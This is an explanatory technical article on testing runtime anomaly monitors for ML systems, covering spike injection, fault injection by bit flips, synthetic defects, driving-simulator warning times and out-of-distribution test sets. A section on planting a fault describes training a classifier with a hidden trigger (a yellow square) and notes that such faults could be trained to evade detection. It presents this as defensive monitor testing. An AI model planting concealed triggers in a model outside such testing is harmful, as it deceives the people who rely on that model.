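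The monitor's score for a reading *x* is |*x* − 20| / (1.4826 × 2). It raises an alarm when the score exceeds 3, which happens for readings below 11.1 or above 28.9 degrees. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve.

The tester takes ten later readings: 15, 17, 18, 19, 20, 20, 21, 22, 23 and 25. None triggers an alarm. The tester then adds a spike of *k* MADs to each reading in turn, for each *k* from 1 to 8.

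| Spike size *k* | Degrees added | Detection rate | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | |
| 2 | 4 | 10% | █ |
| 3 | 6 | 20% | ██ |
| 4 | 8 | 40% | ████ |
| 5 | 10 | 70% | ███████ |
| 6 | 12 | 90% | █████████ |
| 7 | 14 | 100% | ██████████ |
| 8 | 16 | 100% | ██████████ |

The average detection rate is 54%, but it depends on which spikes the tester chose. Using only spikes of 1 to 4 MADs would give 18%, and using only spikes of 5 to 8 would give 90%. Peysakhovich and Sieradzki used a size of 6 throughout their main results, and chose it by experiment to keep the faults detectable. In the example, testing only at that size would make the monitor look excellent.

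An average can also make two different monitors look alike. A second monitor might compare each reading with another thermometer's and detect even a 2-degree difference, but receive the other thermometer's reading only every second hour. It would catch 50% of spikes of every size. To catch more, it would need more frequent data rather than the greater sensitivity that the first monitor needs.

The curve is most informative when compared with the model's own errors. Suppose the demand forecast becomes unusable once the temperature is wrong by 6 degrees, but the monitor catches only 20% of spikes that size and doesn't catch all of them until they reach 14 degrees. Spikes between those sizes can ruin the forecast without setting off the alarm, so testers should put most of their injections in that range. They should also plot the false-alarm rate on unaltered data beside the curve.

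Detection can get worse as the injected anomaly gets stronger. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tests an alarm on a driving model that plans a path and explains its reasoning in words. The alarm depends on how much the wording changes when the researchers add noise to a picture, and it should sound when the planned path becomes unsafe. It caught 79% of the unsafe cases under light noise, with a false-alarm rate of 4%, but only 63% under the heaviest noise, with a false-alarm rate of 27%. The wording and the path became less closely connected as the noise grew. The alarm also did worse in heavy fog than in light fog. It needs a clean copy of every picture for comparison, which no car on the road would have, so it is useful for research but not yet as a working monitor.

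*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) suggests a different reason for a falling curve. Its monitor flags pairs of similar inputs that get different answers. The researchers suspect that heavy corruption changes an image so much that the monitor no longer treats it as similar to the original, and so does not flag the pair.

### Snow, fog and the 2021 benchmark

The traffic-sign benchmark by Ferreira and colleagues is an early example of how much one monitor's results can vary from one image transformation to another. They built 79 test sets from road signs and small photographs of animals and vehicles, using altered images, unfamiliar classes and adversarial inputs. They tested three monitors on LeNet, a classifier with only about 100,000 parameters. The monitor that reconstructs each image scored 0.81 on traffic signs under heavy snow and −0.28 on the same signs under heavy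 fog.

The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines all four outcomes. With D detections, M misses, F false alarms and P correct passes,

MCC = (D × P − F × M) / √[(D + F)(D + M)(P + F)(P + M)].

It is 1 if the monitor is always right, about 0 if it does no better than chance and −1 if it is always wrong. The following counts, scaled to 1,000 photographs, reproduce both scores.

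| Alteration | Detections | Misses | False alarms | Correct passes | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy snow | 780 | 0 | 64 | 156 | 0.81 |
| Heavy fog | 55 | 725 | 64 | 156 | −0.28 |

The monitor flagged every snowy sign, 29% of the clean ones and only 7% of the foggy ones. It may have flagged fewer foggy signs than clean ones because fog removes fine detail and leaves a smooth picture that is easy to reconstruct. The two scores average 0.27, and reporting only that average would make the monitor look mediocre and hide its nearly total failure in fog.

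These counts require some interpretation because the published table appears to have swapped its columns for false alarms and misses. The 29% figure is listed under misses, but it is the same for snow and fog, as a false-alarm rate should be, because the clean photographs don't change. The swap doesn't affect the MCC. A similar swap may affect the study's result for ODIN on Belgian signs. ODIN's threshold was the lowest confidence seen in training, so it should have passed nearly all the German signs, but it reportedly flagged 99% of them.

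The study has other limits. The fog result didn't hold for the animals and vehicles, where the same type of monitor scored 0.47 in heavy fog and −0.01 in heavy snow. Ferreira and colleagues had to choose some thresholds, and they warn that other choices would change the results. The MCC of 0.81 in the snow test also depends on the proportion of snowy photographs, which was about four in five. If only one in a hundred were snowy, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give an MCC of about 0.15. Even so, the gap between the snow and fog scores is a good reason to report each transformation separately.

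### Preventing leaks and giveaways

If injected data gets into the period used to set the threshold, the monitor treats faults as normal. For the nine temperatures in the worked example, an alarm set three standard deviations above the mean would sound at 28.2 degrees. Adding one faulty reading of 44 degrees to the training data would raise the mean to 22.4, nearly triple the standard deviation, and move the alarm to 46.5 degrees, so the monitor would no longer flag that reading. With the median and MAD, the same reading would move the alarm only from 28.9 to 31.6 degrees.

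*Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in methods that search for the cause of a failure. Two methods based on the mean and standard deviation got much worse when the failure was noticed late, because the period treated as normal then included some faulty readings.

A subtler leak occurs when the monitor's developers train it on the same kinds of corruption that the tester will inject. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) measures the effect for a monitor that adjusts a detector's threshold to suit degraded images. The chosen threshold was off by 0.011 on average when training included glass blur, and by 0.110 when it didn't. For Gaussian noise, the error rose only from 0.015 to 0.019, perhaps because other kinds of corruption in the training data resembled it. The tester should therefore hold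 back whole families of faults from training, not just some images from each family.

Injection can also leave traces that real faults wouldn't. If a tester saves the altered pictures as compressed files and leaves the clean ones uncompressed, a monitor could get a high score by detecting compression. To prevent this, the tester can run the clean data through the same program with the severity set to zero. Similarly, for pasted objects, the tester can cut a patch from one normal picture and paste it into another. A monitor that flags many of these harmless pastes is probably responding to the edges of the patch.

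### When an anomaly spreads

Altering one number is straightforward when the parts of a system don't affect each other, but in a network of connected programs it is harder to say which parts should count as faulty.

Madabhushi, Kurup and colleagues (2026), in *From Load Tests to Live Streams*, monitor the more than 200 microservices (small programs) behind Amazon's Prime Video. Their monitor learns the pattern of traffic between services and flags any service whose place in that pattern changes. For a controlled test, they chose a path of five services joined by four links and increased the recorded traffic on selected links by random percentages. They labelled the services at both ends of each altered link as anomalous. The monitor's precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 96%, and its false-alarm rate was 0.08%, but it detected only 58% of the labelled services.

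It isn't clear how many of the undetected 42% are real misses. If service A suddenly sends more requests to service B, B may be in trouble while A is working normally, yet both are labeled anomalous. Madabhushi and colleagues attribute the low detection rate to their assumption that an anomaly fully affects every connected service. But the altered records can also understate an anomaly's effects. In a live system, an overloaded B might slow down or send more requests to C, and changing only the recorded traffic between A and B doesn't reproduce those effects.

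The monitor found every affected service in the first two of the three real incidents examined. In the third, a new feature in one service broke an apparently unrelated service outside the affected path, and the monitor missed it.

A tester can reduce errors in the measured detection and false-alarm rates by using three labels instead of two: services whose data the tester changed directly, services that the change might have affected, and the rest. The tester then calculates the detection rate from the first group and the false-alarm rate from the last, and reports the middle group separately. Injecting the fault into a running system avoids part of this problem because the fault then spreads to other services by itself.

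### Generating defects for industrial inspection

Scratches, dents and contamination are hard to describe with formulas. Factories also produce few defective parts, so inspection teams often have hundreds of pictures of good parts and almost none of bad ones. They can make artificial defects by cutting and pasting patches, filling random blotches with a foreign texture, or using an image generator.

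The best way to create anomalous images depends on the defect. *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data* (2023) compares images from a diffusion model, a common type of image generator, with cut-and-paste images. The diffusion images were closer to natural variation, such as a different species of flower, while the cut-and-paste images were closer to small local faults, such as a bent pin on a chip.

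*FLASH* (Das, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. A model that processes both pictures and text describes a plausible defect for a picture of a good part, and an image generator redraws the picture with that defect. The generator may also shift or recolour the rest of the picture slightly, so the program aligns the new picture with the original and compares them to find the defect's exact outline. Many earlier methods choose the outline first and have the generator fill it, so the label covers undamaged material if the generated scratch is smaller than the outline.

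The program cuts out the defect, checks that it is visible and plausible, and stores it. It can then paste the defect onto other good parts in different places and sizes. To hide the join, it matches the colours to the new surface and places the blending edge in the surrounding material, away from the defect. Finally, Das and colleagues subtract the original picture from the finished one, because any change far from the defect would be an artefact that a monitor could pick up. They estimate that 90 pictures take about 98 seconds this way, compared with 22 minutes using a method that generates every picture from scratch, although their figure leaves out some of the preparation.

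### Checking generated defects against real ones

An injected defect may look convincing in an image and still be a poor substitute for a real one. A team with even a few real defects can check for this in several ways.

Das and colleagues substitute generated defects for real ones when setting a detector's threshold. They train the detector once and test it on real defects with that threshold, then set the threshold using the real defects and compare the results. They measure F1, which combines precision and detection rate into one score from 0% to 100%. With their main detector, F1 for whole images was 78.1% using the threshold from generated defects and 83.6% using the one from real defects, which looks like a small loss.

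The scores for individual products are less reassuring. On glass vials, all five detectors scored exactly 85.71% with generated defects, while the main detector scored 99.5% with real ones. A detector that flagged every picture would also score 85.71% if three quarters of the vials were defective. The scores for fabric, rice and sheet metal are also identical across all five detectors. The generated defects seem to have often led to a threshold so low that the detectors flagged every picture. The scores for marking defective pixels don't have this problem, and they show a bigger gap, 38.4% against 51.5%. A tester who runs this check should work out what a monitor that flags everything would score.

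A second check trains a classifier on generated defects and tests it on real ones. The results can differ between products. *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers* (2026) applied this check to the standard boxes used to carry parts around factories, and the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.70. Adding 5% of the available real defects to the training data raised this to 0.81, and adding 10% raised it to 0.88. On a public dataset of textured surfaces, training on generated defects alone worked as well as training on a mixture with 10% of the real ones.

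The same work also treats each picture as a point in space, whose coordinates are the long list of numbers a neural network produces from the picture. Artificial defects should move the points away from those of good parts in the same direction as real defects do. For one type of box, the two directions were 73 degrees apart, where 90 would mean that they had nothing in common. The directions for two halves of the real defects differed by 23 degrees, so chance variation explains only a small part of the gap.

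If a team only needs to choose between monitors, the generated defects just have to rank the candidates roughly correctly. *Visual Anomaly Synthesis for Model Selection in Data Scarcity* (2026) measures how much AUROC a team loses by using generated defects to pick a detector for each product, compared with knowing the best one. The loss was 0.016 with faint defects and about 0.025 with moderate or severe ones. Using the best single detector for every product would have lost 0.029. Most detectors can find a large, obvious defect, so faint ones better distinguish good detectors from bad ones.

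## Injecting faults into a running system

Testers have to run the whole system to find out whether a monitor's alarm comes early enough and whether the response prevents an accident. An altered photograph can show only whether the monitor raises an alarm, because nothing happens afterwards. Testers also have to break part of the running system to test for faults in the computer, in the software that feeds the model and in the model itself. Ferreira and colleagues found in their survey that most research on monitors concentrates on detection, although safety engineers also expect a monitor to trigger a suitable recovery.

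### Flipping bits

The textbook chapter *Robust AI* divides hardware faults into three kinds. A transient fault happens once and does no lasting damage, such as when a cosmic ray changes one bit of memory from 0 to 1. A permanent fault, such as a bit stuck at 0, remains. An intermittent fault comes and goes, often because of a loose connection or an ageing part.

Testers commonly imitate a transient fault by flipping one bit in a weight (a number the network learned in training) or an activation (a number it computes while processing an input). A flipped bit in a weight can affect every input until somebody reloads the model, while one in an activation affects only the input being processed.

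Many networks store these values as 32-bit floating-point numbers. One bit *S* gives the sign, eight bits give the exponent *E*, and 23 bits give the fraction *F*:

value = (−1)^*S* × 2^(*E* − 127) × (1 + *F*/2^23).

For the number 0.5, *S* and *F* are 0 and *E* is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top bit of *E* gives 11111110, or 254. This changes the value to 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38, while most other flips change it far less.

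| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Second exponent bit | 2.7 × 10^−20 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |

The effect of a bit flip also depends on the starting value. Flipping the top exponent bit turns 1 into infinity, 1.5 into NaN ("not a number", the code for an invalid result) and 3 into almost zero. Most trained weights are smaller than 1, so this flip usually makes them enormous. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) cites experiments in which flipping just one of a weight's most significant bits made a network's output nearly random.

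A network with a million 32-bit weights has 32 million weight bits, so testers usually flip only a sample of them. *TreeFI* (2026) presents a method that groups the values in each layer into ranges that respond similarly to flips, then injects more faults into the ranges that matter most for estimating the failure rate. The method needed up to 72.1 times fewer injections than a one-shot sampling method.

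Testers can also choose the most damaging bits to flip. *BitFlipScope* (2025) selects bits by the size of the weight and how strongly it affects the output, in order to test a method for locating faults in large language models. A sample like this can test whether a monitor detects serious damage, but it can't show how often a random flip would cause such damage.

### Masked faults and silent errors

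Many bit flips don't change the output, and engineers call these faults masked. For example, if a damaged weight multiplies an activation of zero, the product is still zero unless the weight has become infinite or NaN. If the output becomes wrong, the monitor may detect the error or miss it.

*Robust AI* describes a silent error at Facebook, where a program checked that each compressed file had a valid size before opening it. A fault occasionally made the program compute a size of zero for a valid file, and entries went missing from the resulting database. The fault was hard to find because the same computation sometimes gave the right answer.

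Suppose a tester injects 1,000 bit flips, each while the model processes an input that it normally gets right.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Output still right | 20 | 880 |
| Output wrong | 60 | 40 |

The monitor detected 60 of the 100 errors, so its detection rate is 60%. The model and monitor together handled 96% of the 1,000 faults, since only 40 led to silent errors. Reporting only the 96% could mislead readers about the monitor, because 90% of the faults would have caused no error even without it.

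Monitors can also miss extreme values. A weight of 10^38 often makes the score for one class far larger than the others, so the classifier reports complete confidence and a monitor that flags low confidence raises no alarm. A box monitor should catch the same fault easily if it watches an affected layer, because the activations lie far outside their usual range.

Even the box monitor can miss a fault that produces NaN ("not a number"). The 32-bit format can hold numbers up to about 3.4 × 10^38, and anything larger becomes infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN, and in most programming languages any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. A monitor written as "raise an alarm if the score is above the threshold" will therefore raise no alarm when the score is NaN. Writing the rule as "pass only if the score is at or below the threshold" fixes this, and testers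 should inject a NaN to check.

### Tools for injecting hardware faults

PyTorchFI changes weights or activations while a network runs in PyTorch, a widely used software library. *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* (2022), which used it on simulated cars, lists the steps:

1. Choose the kind of error, such as a flipped bit or a random value.
2. Choose the layer and the position within it, or several positions.
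3. Decide whether every input in a batch gets the same error.
4. Run the network with the error in place.

*Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (2023) describes an extension that also saves the location of each fault and the value before and after. In *TensorFI*, Chen, Narayanan and colleagues (2020) present a similar tool for programs written with TensorFlow, a library like PyTorch, and use it on 12 machine-learning programs.

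These tools are convenient, but a real fault in a chip may not resemble a change to a single weight. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) rejects software-level injection because faults injected that way don't spread realistically through the computation. The researchers flipped bits in a graphics processor's registers just before it multiplied matrices, and restored them right afterwards. They injected faults more often than operators of large training systems report them, so they describe the experiments as stress tests. A tester with limited time could use a tool like PyTorchFI to compare monitors, then repeat a small sample of the injections at the hardware level.

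### Breaking the software around the model

A deployed model depends on other programs to fetch, convert and deliver its data. Ready-made tools are little help in injecting faults into these programs. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) compares eight tools for machine-learning libraries and finds that none covers faults in configuration or code. However, Chen and colleagues say that TensorFI, one of the eight, can inject software faults. The disagreement may be over whether corrupting an operation's result counts as injecting a bug.

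Testers can write many of these faults themselves and inject them into a test copy of the system. The examples below use the earlier electricity forecast and traffic-sign classifier.

| Fault | How to inject it | Why a monitor might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Stale features (old values of the model's inputs) | Deliver each temperature 24 hours late | The readings are realistic and keep changing |
| Changed schema (the agreed names, types and units of the data) | Rename the temperature column, so the program fills in 0 | 0 degrees is an ordinary winter temperature |
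| Wrong preprocessing | Swap red and blue in every image | The monitor may read the image before the swap |
| Mismatched version | Load a new classifier with the old list of class names | The activations and confidence are normal, but the names are wrong |

A longer delay can be harder to detect than a shorter one. Yesterday's noon temperature is probably closer to today's noon temperature than this morning's temperature at six is, so a monitor that compares the readings with another thermometer's could notice a six-hour delay more easily than a 24-hour one. Checking the time stamps would catch both delays, unless the faulty program also writes new time stamps. The tester should try delayed readings with their original time stamps and with new ones.

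A monitor can detect the colour swap only if it reads the converted picture rather than the camera's original. Even then, it could miss the swap if it measures only average brightness, because swapping two colours doesn't change the average pixel value.

The monitor can also be out of date. If engineers retrain the classifier but keep the box monitor's old activation ranges, the monitor may flag nearly everything or miss most errors. This fault is worth injecting because an ordinary update could cause it.

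### Confirming that the fault took effect

An injection program can run without errors and still fail to cause a fault. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in *DIAGDBENCH*, for which they had language models write thousands of programs to cause faults in databases. The faults were practice for AI agents that diagnose and repair them. A typical failed program locked some rows of a table to block queries, but the queries all finished normally.

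Their check compares the same work before and after the injection:

1. Run a fixed set of queries on the healthy database and record the performance.
2. Inject the fault.
3. Run the same queries again and look for delays or errors.

About one in six of the 8,836 initial candidates had no substantial effect, which left 7,394. Even a clear effect doesn't prove that the intended fault caused it. Some candidates were meant to fill the disk but never did. An experienced database administrator reviewed 600 of the hardest cases to find mismatches like this.

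The same check works for a model, with a fixed set of inputs in place of the queries. Suppose a tester makes 100 injections, 16 of which do nothing, and the monitor flags 70 of the other 84. Its detection rate is 83%, but including the 16 that did nothing would lower it to 70%.

The tester should also record whether the targeted value changed, as the PyTorchFI extension does, to tell failed injections from masked faults. If the value didn't change, the injection failed and doesn't belong in the results. If the value changed but the answers didn't, the fault was masked and should stay in the results, because masked faults show how often the monitor raises an alarm over harmless damage.

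A final run with the fault removed is also useful. If the system is still slow or producing wrong results, the cause may be something else, such as a busy computer or damage left over from the injection.

### Planting a fault in the model

A model can misbehave even when the hardware, software and input are all normal. To test whether a monitor can detect this, a tester can train a model to misbehave on a known signal, called a trigger. For a traffic-sign classifier, the procedure could be:

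1. Choose a trigger, such as a small yellow square, and a wrong answer, such as 80.
2. Add pictures of signs with yellow squares to the training data and label them all 80.
3. Train the model, then check that it still reads ordinary signs well and reliably answers 80 when it sees the square.
4. Train a second model on the same pictures with their correct labels.
5. Run the monitor on both models, using signs with and without the square.

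The monitor should raise an alarm when the first model misreads a sign with a yellow square. If it also raises alarms when the second model reads the same signs correctly, it has probably learned to detect yellow squares. Signs with other stickers make good look-alikes.

Planted behaviour may be easier to detect than behaviour that arises by itself. The tester has taught the model one consistent link between a trigger and a response, which may leave a clear pattern in its activations. Unplanned behaviour could depend on many combinations of circumstances and have no single pattern. A monitor's developers may also have used models made in the same way to develop it. But a tester could train the model to hide the planted fault, which might make it harder to find than a natural one. A monitor's score on planted faults could therefore overstate or understate its ability to detect natural ones.

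Another approach is to damage the training process and let the model fail wherever it happens to. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tested monitors on recordings of such models in a driving simulator. The models drove in ordinary sunshine but sometimes left the road. One of the monitors, SelfOracle, reconstructs each camera image and treats a poor reconstruction as suspicious. Another compares the steering angles of ten driving models and raises an alarm when they differ too much.

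| Failures detected in advance | 1 second before | 2 seconds before | 3 seconds before |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle, extreme weather | 100% | 96% | 89% |
| SelfOracle, faulty models | 82% | 49% | 41% |
| Ten models, extreme weather | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ten models, faulty models | 100% | 97% | 87% |

SelfOracle uses only the image, and the images looked normal until the faulty car began to go wrong. The group of ten did much better, but its members were healthy models, trained separately, that only scored the recordings. They may have disagreed because the car was drifting and the view had become unusual, so the result doesn't show that a faulty model's own uncertainty would reveal the fault. In extreme weather, the group also raised more false alarms, with about 42% of its alarms correct, compared with 72% for SelfOracle.

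### Measuring warning time

Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, introduced the monitor SelfOracle and tested it on three driving models. They ran 72 simulations on three tracks, in sunshine and seven other conditions, such as rain, snow and fog after dark. The cars drove at up to 30 mph. An alarm counted as a detection only if it came during a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road.

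The best version of the monitor detected 405 of 526 failures, or 77%. It raised false alarms in 11.9% of the harmless windows in changed conditions and 4.6% of those in sunshine, according to the paper's table of results (the introduction gives 1% for sunshine). Each window lasts about three seconds, so the 4.6% rate means roughly one false alarm per minute of ordinary driving in sunshine. A stricter threshold cut that rate to 0.2%, but the monitor then detected only 56% of failures.

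SelfOracle performed almost as well when it had to give six seconds' warning. Stocco and colleagues advise caution about this result because they made the weather worse gradually, and the images were already unusual long before most failures. An alarm six seconds before a crash may only be a response to the rain. One way to check is to compare how often the monitor raises alarms before crashes with how often it does so in equally heavy rain when no crash follows.

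In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) tested a newer monitor on Apollo, Baidu's complete driving system, in the CARLA simulator. The monitor reads messages between Apollo's parts, including the objects detected and the planned path, and predicts whether the car will crash within three seconds. They set the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 1% of frames and required three warnings in a row. The monitor detected 33% of collisions on a highway and 83% at an intersection, with average warning times of 2.03 and 2.07 seconds. Those averages exclude collisions without a valid warning, which made up two thirds of the highway collisions.

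The number of consecutive warnings matters because a system may ignore a brief alarm. With a looser threshold, SelfOracle detected 97% of the highway collisions if one warning was enough, but only 12% if ten in a row were required. The newer monitor's detection rate fell from 81% to 35%. The test set had only 25 highway collisions, so small differences between these figures mean little.

The warning time needed depends on the response. Suppose a car is heading for a stationary obstacle at speed *v*, its brakes take *d* seconds to respond, and it then slows at a rate *a*. It travels *vd* before it starts braking and *v*²/2*a* while it stops, so it needs at least *d* + *v*/2*a* seconds of warning. The table assumes a delay of half a second.

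| Speed | Dry road (*a* = 7 m/s²) | Wet road (*a* = 4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 1.5 s | 2.2 s |
| 108 km/h | 2.6 s | 4.3 s |

A two-second warning is therefore enough at 50 km/h on a dry road but not in the other three cases. The required warning time is different if the other vehicle is moving. Cheng and colleagues took their three-second limit from research on tightening seat belts before a crash, and they note that three seconds may not be enough to avoid one.

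The share of all failures with enough warning is more useful to report than the average warning time. Suppose a monitor misses four of ten collisions and gives 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 3.5 and 5 seconds' warning of the other six. The average for those six is 2.5 seconds. If the car needs 2.6 seconds to stop, the warnings could prevent only three of the ten collisions.

### Measuring whether the response helps

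The emergency-landing drone mentioned earlier shows how a higher detection rate can make the final outcome worse. For *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022) built a system that photographs the ground from about 50 metres, labels each pixel and ranks possible landing zones. A monitor checks the zones from best to worst until it accepts one. If it rejects them all, the drone opens a parachute where it is.

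The researchers added five kinds of disturbance, such as fog and motion blur, to 70 photographs. They gave each zone a hazard score from 0 to 1, with 1 for any zone that contained a road, car or building. They then measured how much the monitor reduced the hazard score of the zone the system finally chose.

The basic monitor relabels the area around a zone at full resolution. One addition makes it more cautious when a pixel could be either safe or unsafe. Another runs the network ten times with parts of it switched off at random and measures how much the outputs vary.

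| Photographs and monitor | Unsafe zones rejected | Safe zones rejected | Hazard reduction | Time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, basic | 82% | 11% | 0.144 | 2.1 s |
| Clear, ten runs | 82% | 11% | 0.148 | 34.5 s |
| Motion blur, basic | 94% | 51% | 0.026 | 0.6 s |
| Shifted pixels, basic | 70% | 14% | 0.134 | 2.3 s |
| Shifted pixels, cautious | 81% | 25% | 0.053 | 3.1 s |

With shifted pixels, the cautious monitor rejected more of both the unsafe and the safe zones but reduced the hazard by less than half as much. Motion blur produced the highest detection rate in the table and the smallest benefit.

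The ten runs added almost nothing on clear photographs and took over half a minute. The hazard score doesn't include that delay, although Guerin and colleagues note that waiting can raise the risk of a collision or power failure. The test also uses still photographs, so it measures the choice of landing zone but not whether the drone could reach it.

In a closed-loop simulation, each response changes what happens next. *AutoAgent0* (2026) adds a monitor and a recovery planner to existing driving models. The monitor checks each planned path against the rules for safe driving. If it rejects every path, the recovery planner tries manoeuvres such as braking, going round an obstacle or reversing. In simulated tests on unusual roads, the system nearly eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals. In some cases, the car avoided a collision but then stopped and could not find a safe way forward,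 so it failed to complete its journey.

To separate the monitor's effect from luck, the tester should run each scenario twice from the same starting conditions, once with the monitor's response switched on and once with it off. The tester should then count both the accidents the response prevented and those it caused. The test should also include runs without faults.

### How realistic the simulator is

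Cheng and colleagues warn that simulators can't fully reproduce real sensors, vehicle movement or traffic. They reduced one part of the problem by making Apollo process simulated camera and sensor data. Many earlier tests gave the driving system the true positions of nearby vehicles, which removed its usual detection errors. Those tests can't show how a monitor performs when the system fails to detect something, such as a pedestrian.

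Other gaps between simulation and reality depend on the fault. Stocco and colleagues made rain by adding up to 10,000 moving particles per second to the scene. This obscures the view, but a realistic test of braking in the rain also needs a slippery road. Similarly, a simulator with no traffic behind the car makes unnecessary emergency stops look harmless.

A simulation can also misrepresent timing. If it pauses while the monitor calculates, even a very slow monitor will seem to respond immediately. The simulated clock should keep running, preferably with the monitor on the same kind of computer as in the real vehicle. Cheng and colleagues' monitor takes about 6 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, well within Apollo's control cycle of 50 to 100 milliseconds. The drone monitor needs 34.5 seconds, a delay that pausing the simulation would hide.

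A team with some real recordings can recreate a few of those drives in the simulator and compare the monitor's scores on the real and simulated versions. If ordinary simulated driving gets much higher scores than ordinary real driving, a threshold chosen in the simulator won't suit the real car. Similar scores are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that scores would also match in crashes unless some real recordings include failures or near misses.

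## Building test sets of unfamiliar inputs

A monitor also has to deal with things its model never learned, such as a new kind of road sign. Testers usually collect these inputs instead of making them. They label every one as an input the monitor should flag, but many published sets of "unfamiliar" images contain familiar objects, sometimes in more than half of the pictures.

### Withheld classes and borrowed datasets

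*Testing the Test* (Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2026) describes two standard ways to build a test set of unfamiliar inputs. The tester can withhold some classes from training and use them as the unfamiliar inputs. For example, a sign classifier could learn 40 of the 43 German signs, leaving three for the test. The tester can also take the unfamiliar inputs from another dataset, such as photographs of animals.

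Road signs withheld from training come from the same cameras and roads as the signs used in training, so the monitor can't distinguish them by picture quality. However, the tester has to train a new model without them, so the test measures a model similar to the deployed one, not the deployed model itself. The tester can use a borrowed dataset with the deployed model, but its images may differ from the training data in lighting, resolution or compression as well as in content.

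The test is usually harder when the unfamiliar classes closely resemble the familiar ones, because a monitor has fewer features to tell them apart. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) grades unfamiliar aircraft this way. An easy one comes from a manufacturer that the model has never seen, a medium one belongs to a new family by a known manufacturer, and a hard one is a new variant within a known family. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026), which presents software for building text classifiers, uses a similar scale that runs from withheld classes in a familiar category, through other categories and other datasets, to computer-generated gibberish.

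Most papers on unfamiliar images treat a familiar image as the "positive" case, so their "false positive" is a miss, meaning an unfamiliar image that the monitor passes. Their usual measure, FPR95, is the miss rate when the monitor passes 95% of familiar images, which is a 5% false-alarm rate. Miss rates in this section use that threshold unless stated otherwise.

In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) used both constructions. They photographed more than three million small objects falling through an industrial sorting machine and trained classifiers on foods such as almonds and wheat. They then tested 22 monitors on other foods, non-food objects, photographs from public datasets and synthetic images that imitate camera and transmission failures. The best monitor was GRAM, which searches the activations of several layers for unusual patterns. The table compares it with a simple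 check of the classifier's confidence.

| Unfamiliar images | GRAM misses | GRAM misses at 1% false alarms | Confidence check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other foods | 35.7% | 54.6% | 68.8% |
| Non-food objects | 19.8% | 36.9% | 60.7% |
| Public datasets | 0.0% | 0.0% | 57.2% |
| Synthetic failures | 0.4% | 2.4% | 62.4% |

A test with only borrowed photographs would have made GRAM look perfect. It would still have shown that the confidence check was weak, so distant images help rule out weak monitors. The middle column matters because a food producer usually can't afford to throw away 5% of its good products, as Krumpl and colleagues point out.

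People can only roughly judge which unfamiliar images will be hard for a monitor to detect. When the familiar classes were kinds of almond, GRAM missed 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts, though few people would mistake either for almonds.

### Checking that a withheld class is really new

The withheld class has to be missing from the training data of both the model and the monitor. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) tested a monitor on scanned documents, with memos as the unfamiliar class, but the model had trained on memos. The monitor correctly scored them as familiar, and the test counted this as failure. The resulting AUROC was 0.326, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

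Balachandran turned this into a check that doesn't require retraining the main model. The tester trains a simple classifier on labeled data to separate the suspect class from the familiar ones. If the classifier separates them almost perfectly while every monitor does badly, the class has probably leaked into training. On 52 trial cases, the check caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean cases. A tester who has the training records can search them for the class first.

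A correctly withheld class can still overlap with the familiar ones. Ascárate and colleagues withheld each class in turn from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ran three simple monitors on the raw pixels. The monitors scored the withheld class as more normal than the familiar images in 43% of cases, compared with only 3% for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Reversing the score wouldn't help, because other withheld classes would then be scored as more normal than the familiar images, and nobody knows in advance which kind of anomaly will arrive.

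To predict this problem, Ascárate and colleagues find the nearest neighbours of each image and calculate the share that belong to a different class. The average share was 0.76 for CIFAR-10 and 0.24 for Fashion-MNIST. Random mixing of ten equal classes would give about 0.9, so raw pixels provide little information about the class of a CIFAR-10 image. A trained network may separate the classes much better, so the tester should compute the overlap from the same features that the monitor uses. This check doesn't replace the search for leaks, because it did no better than chance at telling leaked classes from clean ones when Balachandran tried it on the 52 trial cases.

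Pretraining is a less certain problem. Many image models first train on a very large collection, then on the classes they will recognise, so they may have already seen the "unfamiliar" objects. Krumpl and colleagues warn that this can inflate results. *In or Out?*, an earlier comparison by Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), found that pretraining helped many monitors overall but gave no particular advantage on the unfamiliar classes that had appeared in it.

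### Familiar objects in borrowed datasets

Bitterwolf and colleagues mainly study contamination, the presence of familiar objects in a test set that should contain none. They examined the test sets that researchers pair with ImageNet-1k, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that is the standard training data for image classifiers. They looked at 400 random images from each set and ignored the unclear ones. Familiar objects appeared in 59.5% of the images from Places, a collection of scenes, and 57.0% of those from Species, a collection of living things. They appeared in only 2.5% of the images from a selection of plants from the nature website iNaturalist.

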